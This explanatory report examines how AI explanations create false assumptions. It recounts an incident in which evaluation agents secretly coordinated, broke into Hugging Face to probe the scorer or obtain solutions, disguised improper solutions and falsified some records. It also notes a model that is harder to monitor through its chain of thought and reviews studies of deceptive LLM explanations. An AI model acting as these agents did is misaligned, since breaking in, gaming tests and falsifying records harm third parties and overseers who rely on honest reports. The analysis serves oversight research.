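The experiments on the prompts were more informative than the tools and cost one or two dollars per investigation. They establish what affected the model's behaviour, regardless of what the model writes about itself. But someone has to notice that the behaviour is odd and think of the right changes to the prompts.

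### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

A security incident in July 2026 shows how much work it can take to find out what language models were trying to do. OpenAI was testing AI agents (language models that can run commands and use other software) on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The obvious explanation for the break-in was that the models wanted the test answers. OpenAI wrote that they had inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions and had looked for secret information to cheat with. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's statement that the models broke in "to obtain test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database", and The Decoder also reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions.

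METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reached a different conclusion in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seemed mainly interested in how the scorer (the software that would mark their tasks) worked, and less in stealing answers.

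Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, which was to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out the flags without exploiting the weakness. They believed they could not use these flags because the scorer would read the records of their work and fail any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. They had got this idea from a paper about ExploitGym. But OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and METR concluded that the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

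In this report's terms, the agents' goal was to pass the test, and they acted on a false belief about how OpenAI would mark it. A company that accepted the earlier account, that the agents wanted answers, might have locked up its solutions, which would have done little to stop agents that already had the flags.

METR was only moderately sure of the motive. It used AI agents to analyse the records of 100 of the attackers that had joined during the busiest hour and to label each one's apparent reason or reasons for joining.

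| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Attackers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent of the attacking agents were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 per cent were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help. Software running on GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the motives, and METR's staff did not have time to check the labels closely. The same model was behind about 5 per cent of the attackers, and METR found that the software tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose records it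 was reading.

The agents' other activities support METR's interpretation. Before the attack, most of their joint work went into making improper solutions look legitimate to the scorer. But nearly nine in ten attackers also showed interest in solutions or other agents' records, so the earlier account was more incomplete than false.

Ordinary users could not have made this correction. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their unedited chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They also interviewed nine researchers and used computing credits worth about $400,000. The agents had falsified parts of some records, although the only cases METR found were small tests. The investigation shows that experts can revise an assumption about a system's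 goals if they can read enough of what it wrote. It provides no evidence that a short explanation would have led anyone else to revise that assumption.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

METR's findings relied heavily on agents being candid in their chains of thought. Many wrote, for example, that the attack was outside their assigned task. Newer models may reveal less. On 3 September 2026, a week after METR's report, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer was less able to detect unwanted behaviour from what it wrote and did. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a more detailed OpenAI document that calls the decrease "substantial".

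OpenAI's overview gives no rates for this, so the change is hard to compare with the hint tests. Most of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, which show what a model can do under instruction rather than what it usually does. OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks. But if the flagging system relied on the chain of thought, some of that drop could reflect misbehaviour that had become harder to see.

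Experiments would depend less on what a model writes. To test METR's conclusion, researchers could tell new agents that Hugging Face held solutions but no information about the scorer, and see whether they still attacked a simulated copy of the site. If most of them did not, that would be stronger evidence of their motive than anything in their chains of thought. METR could not run new experiments on the model behind about 95 per cent of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

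## How such explanations create new false assumptions

Even a faithful explanation can leave its reader with a new false assumption. Suppose a porter has never wondered what the linen cart can perceive, and then reads on its screen, "The cart believes there is a wall here." He learns something true, but he may also conclude that the cart looks at the corridor and forms a view of it much as he does, and that because it can recognise a wall, it can also recognise a porter.

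### Filling in what an explanation leaves out

In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue that people attribute behaviour to an actor that represents the world and acts on that representation. When an explanation leaves out part of this account, people fill it in by imagining what they would have thought or wanted in the actor's place.

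The paper's main example is a self-driving car that crashed into a wall. Debris on the camera caused the software to read a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h. The car drove at 50 km/h, hit a bump it could not observe, left the road and crashed. In the table below, the first two columns follow the paper's account, and the third gives wrong guesses a reader might make.

| Part of the explanation | In the crash | Possible guess if this part is missing |
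|---|---|---|
| What caused the belief | Debris covered the camera. | The sign was faded, so the car will read the next one correctly. |
| The belief and the goal | The car took the limit to be 50 and aimed to drive at 50. | The car knew the limit and was in a hurry. |
| Causes that did not affect the belief | There was a hidden bump in the road. | Speed alone caused the crash. |
| The alternative for comparison | With a clean camera, the car would have driven at 20. | With a clearer sign, the car would have driven at 20. |

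A belief-and-goal explanation gives the system's belief but not what caused it. Suppose a car misreads a speed limit sign because there is debris on its camera. The explanation "The car believed the limit was 50" is true, but a reader who assumes the sign was faded will trust the car at the next sign, even though the debris is still there. Jacovi and colleagues describe a similar error with software that classifies a cat as a carnivore because it recognises whiskers. The software may have mistaken blades of grass for whiskers. A reader who assumes it found real whiskers will not expect it to answer "carnivore" for a picture with grass and no whiskers.

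They conclude that an effective explanation must be coherent, meaning that further behaviour does not contradict what the reader has understood. It should also be complete, covering all the parts in the table, and interactive, so that the reader and the explainer can find contradictions and resolve them through further explanation.

This argument is conceptual, and Jacovi and colleagues did not test it on users. They cite an experiment by Ehsan and colleagues (2021) in which both AI students and people without that background read human-like intentions into AI behaviour. The effect was stronger when the explanations were in ordinary language, as they would be on the cart's screen.

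Coherence is also a weak standard for detecting false assumptions. Jacovi and colleagues accept an explanation as correct enough if a reasonable search finds no contradiction, and they deliberately do not require it to be correct. The nurse's belief that the cart is polite could pass that test for months, because it fits every stop at the glass door. Interaction wouldn't help her either until something made her doubt the belief.

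An explanation may also be incomplete because the system may lack information about why it holds a false belief. An investigator can identify the debris after the crash, but the car could not have done so beforehand. Similarly, the cart cannot report that what it identifies as a wall is really a door.

Jacovi and colleagues list three ways to deal with human-like assumptions. Designers can make the system behave as people assume it does, steer people towards better assumptions, or convince them that the system has no mind. For the cart, the first option would mean fitting sensors that detect people through glass. This would make the nurse's assumption true even if she never read the screen.

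### What mental words add

The porter might have drawn fewer conclusions if the screen had not used the word "believes". In *Mindful Explanations*, Hindennach, Shi and colleagues (2023) examined sentences from 3,533 papers on explainable AI and found many that credited software with awareness ("the model considers") or with making decisions. They then tested how this language affects readers.

Participants read about a farm where an AI model chose a new fertiliser. The fertiliser polluted the groundwater, and many people fell seriously ill. One version of the story gave no explanation of the model. Another said that the model "can make decisions" and followed its mention of the pollution with "The model considers this." A third described the model as taking in data and performing calculations, and said that the information about pollution influenced its output. The analysis covered 199 people,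 about 40 for each of these three versions and two others.

Participants rated how aware the model was of the potential outcome. Compared with no explanation, an explanation in mental terms raised these ratings by 0.84 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.41 to 1.28), and one in terms of calculations raised them by 0.23 (−0.20 to 0.67). The difference between the two explanations was therefore 0.61, with an interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.0 if ratings varied about equally in each group. The wording probably affected the ratings, but the explanations also differed in how much they disclosed about the model's method, which may account for some of the difference.

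The readers' mistake was understandable, because in ordinary English someone who considers a danger is aware of it. A researcher who writes "the model considers this" may mean only that the model used a number in a calculation. Colleagues will probably understand that, but other readers have no reason to interpret the phrase that way.

The effect on responsibility is much less certain. At first, participants who read the mental wording and those who read no explanation held the model about equally responsible. Everyone then learnt that the experts who created the model had known about the side effects, and rated its responsibility again. People who had read no explanation lowered their ratings by 0.43 standard deviations, while those who had read the mental wording hardly changed theirs. Hindennach and colleagues conclude that mental language can conceal human responsibility. But the interval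 for the difference between these changes runs from −0.17 to 1.08, so there may have been no effect.

The other two versions replaced the model with a robot called Jarvis, which knew about the pollution in one version but not in the other. Readers held Jarvis 0.81 standard deviations (0.27 to 1.34) less responsible when it did not know. Saying specifically what a system knows may therefore affect blame more than describing it generally as a decision-maker. If the cart hit the nurse, "The cart did not know you were there" might sound like an excuse, because people often forgive ignorance in one another, but the cart's ignorance is the fault she should report.

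The experiment did not measure whether mental language makes people less aware of a system's limits. Participants judged whether the model was aware of a harm but were not asked what it was unable to do. Someone who reads that the model considers pollution might assume it would reject a fertiliser that polluted even more, but these ratings cannot show whether any participant assumed this.

The roboticist Maartje de Graaf and the psychologist Bertram Malle argue for explanations in mental terms, such as beliefs and goals, saying that people understand explanations best in the terms they already use for one another. Jacovi and colleagues, who build on Malle's research, also expect that people will understand an explanation more as it was intended if it uses these familiar terms. The preference for goals in explanations of driving is consistent with this view.

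Both sides could be right, because readers know what considering involves. That makes "considers" easy to understand, but it may also lead them to assume that the model does all of it. A designer can sometimes avoid this by stating the content of a belief without using a mental verb. "The stored map marks a wall here" lets the nurse know what the cart believes without suggesting that the cart has thought about it.

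Hindennach and colleagues also suggest writing more sentences in which people use the AI system as a tool. A sentence such as "The technicians' map marks a wall here" would also show readers whom to call, but nobody in this experiment read one like it.

### Believing what one reads about motives

A goal explanation is a claim about a system's motive that users usually cannot check. Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, studied how readily people accept such claims. The researchers told each participant one of three things, chosen at random, about a chatbot for mental health support. The 310 participants then spent about half an hour with it, according to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*

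| What participants heard about the chatbot | Share who believed it |
|---|---|
| It cares about your well-being. | 88% |
| It has no motives. | 79% |
| It has malicious intentions and will try to deceive you. | 44% |

Half of each group used a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the other half used a version of ELIZA, a much simpler program from the 1960s. The statement about motives did not change how either program worked, but people who heard that the chatbot cared rated its mental health advice more highly. They also wrote to it more positively, and its replies became more positive in turn. A user with a false idea of the chatbot's motive could thus find support for that idea in replies that the user's own messages had shaped. The effects were stronger with GPT-3.

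These percentages overstate the effect of the statements, because every group received one and some of the 88 per cent might have found the chatbot caring anyway. The researchers also gave the statements before the conversation, whereas a goal explanation comes from the system and concerns a particular action.

The low figure for malicious motives may still mean that people resist honest explanations when the motive is unflattering. Suppose a chatbot recommends an insurance policy because its operator earns a commission. If people do resist such explanations, "I recommended this for the commission" may convince fewer users than "I recommended this to protect your family", although only the first is true. This is an extrapolation, since a chatbot that admits to a commission isn't really admitting to malice.

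### Giving reasons for something false

False reasons can also persuade people about the world, not just about the system. For *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 23,840 ratings from 1,192 people, who judged either news headlines or trivia. Their published paper, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), covers the 589 people who judged headlines.

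Each participant rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the statement true or false, and the participant could revise the rating. About half of the labels were wrong. Some participants saw only the label, and others also saw a reason that GPT-3 had written for it.

Danry and colleagues report that wrongly labelling a false headline as true raised belief in it by 0.71 points, and that adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. Deceptive explanations also lowered belief in true headlines more than wrong labels alone did. Deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones.

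This last comparison does not show that the deceptive texts were more persuasive. Someone who first rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a deceptive one. If people tended to be right at first, deceptive explanations had more room to change their ratings. The comparison with labels alone is a fairer test of what giving a reason adds.

The researchers also checked whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that if the explanation were true, the label would have to be correct. People believed false headlines less, by 0.35 points, when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid (p = .02). For true headlines, validity made no significant difference, and if anything the invalid explanations lowered belief further. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise bad arguments, but this result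 supports that advice only for false headlines, and the experiment did not include any teaching.

Logic would give the nurse only partial protection. Imagine two false messages on the cart's screen:

- "The cart has seen you, because its scanner covers the whole corridor."
- "The cart has seen you, because it stops only for people it has seen."

The first inference is invalid because a scanner can cover a corridor and still miss someone behind glass, which a careful reader could notice. The second inference is valid once the cart has stopped, but its premise is false, and the nurse would need to know how the cart works to find that out.

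People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking, which measures whether they resist the first answer that comes to mind, were not significantly less affected by deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. The researchers suspect overconfidence, but they did not test what these people actually knew.

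### Feeling informed without checking

Explanations can create false assumptions partly because people do not examine them closely. Danry and colleagues describe an experiment by Langer and colleagues (1978) in which people were more likely to comply with a request that came with a reason, even a trivial one. Danry and colleagues also cite the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to overestimate how well one understands something complex.

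Hong and Roth's volunteers may have had this illusion, since GPT-4's explanations raised their confidence far more than their accuracy. Such confidence can lead people to accept a system's output when it is wrong, which is called overreliance. The nurse might similarly read about the wall, feel that she understands the cart, and stop watching it.

One remedy is to make people think before they see the system's answer. Danry and colleagues describe a study of healthy food choices that restricted access to an AI system's recommendations in three ways. People relied less on wrong advice but found the restricted versions more demanding to use. Another remedy is to replace the explanation with a question. In an earlier experiment by Danry and colleagues (2023), people were better at recognising logically flawed statements when an AI system asked them questions than when an always-correct system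 explained the answer.

The cart's screen could display the question "Do you think the cart has detected you?" This might prompt the nurse to put her assumption into words, as the participant who wondered about song lyrics did. Such questions suit a hospital pharmacist reviewing a recommended dose better than a nurse with an alarm ringing, who has no time for them. A question can also suggest something false. For example, "Did you notice the cart waiting for you?" would reinforce the nurse's mistake.

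Steyvers and colleagues tested rewording a language model's explanations to match its internal confidence. This may be less of a burden on users, since it requires no extra step from them.

### A short warning

Counterfactual explanations show what a system's decision depends on, but people may think they show what would happen in the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* by asking people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary.

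In the first experiment, 93 people considered nine factors, ranging from an advanced degree to an office plant. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learnt that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that someone called Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group learnt this too, and also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor. For example, they read that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

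Participants rated how strongly they would expect people with each factor to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of a raise. The explanations strengthened the recommendations but did not significantly change the expectations beyond the effect of the prediction alone. People became more willing to treat buying a plant, for example, as a way to get a higher salary. The explanation correctly described the AI system in the story, but readers drew a false belief about salaries from it.

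The second experiment added a note for half of its 271 participants. For those who read the explanations, the note stated that "AI systems learn correlations in data" and that neither the factors nor the explanations necessarily identified causes of higher pay. With the note, their recommendations were significantly lower (p = .01) and no longer differed significantly from those of people who had seen the prediction without an explanation.

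This is encouraging, but both experiments used the same salary task, and the note was hard to miss because it had its own page and participants saw a reminder before they answered. Recommendations also fell for almost all factors, although an advanced degree may well raise someone's pay, so the note may have discouraged some good advice along with the bad.

A similar warning could accompany a belief-and-goal explanation. Tešić and Hahn tested only counterfactual explanations and beliefs about causes, so we can only infer that it would work. Their warning was also easier to write, because they knew in advance which wrong conclusion people would draw. Readers of the cart's screen could draw several wrong conclusions, and each would need a different warning.

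| Possible warning | False assumption it addresses |
|---|---|
| "'Believes' refers only to what is stored on the cart's map." | The cart understands the corridor as a person would. |
| "The cart may stop without having detected you." | The cart has seen me. |
| "The cart's route does not depend on courtesy." | The cart is being polite. |

The second warning is the most useful to the nurse, but it would appear at every stop, even when the cart has detected someone and is letting them pass. If people then wait for a cart that is waiting for them, the hospital may decide to remove the warning. People could also stop noticing it. Tešić and Hahn's participants read their note in a session of less than ten minutes, whereas the nurse would see the warning on every shift.
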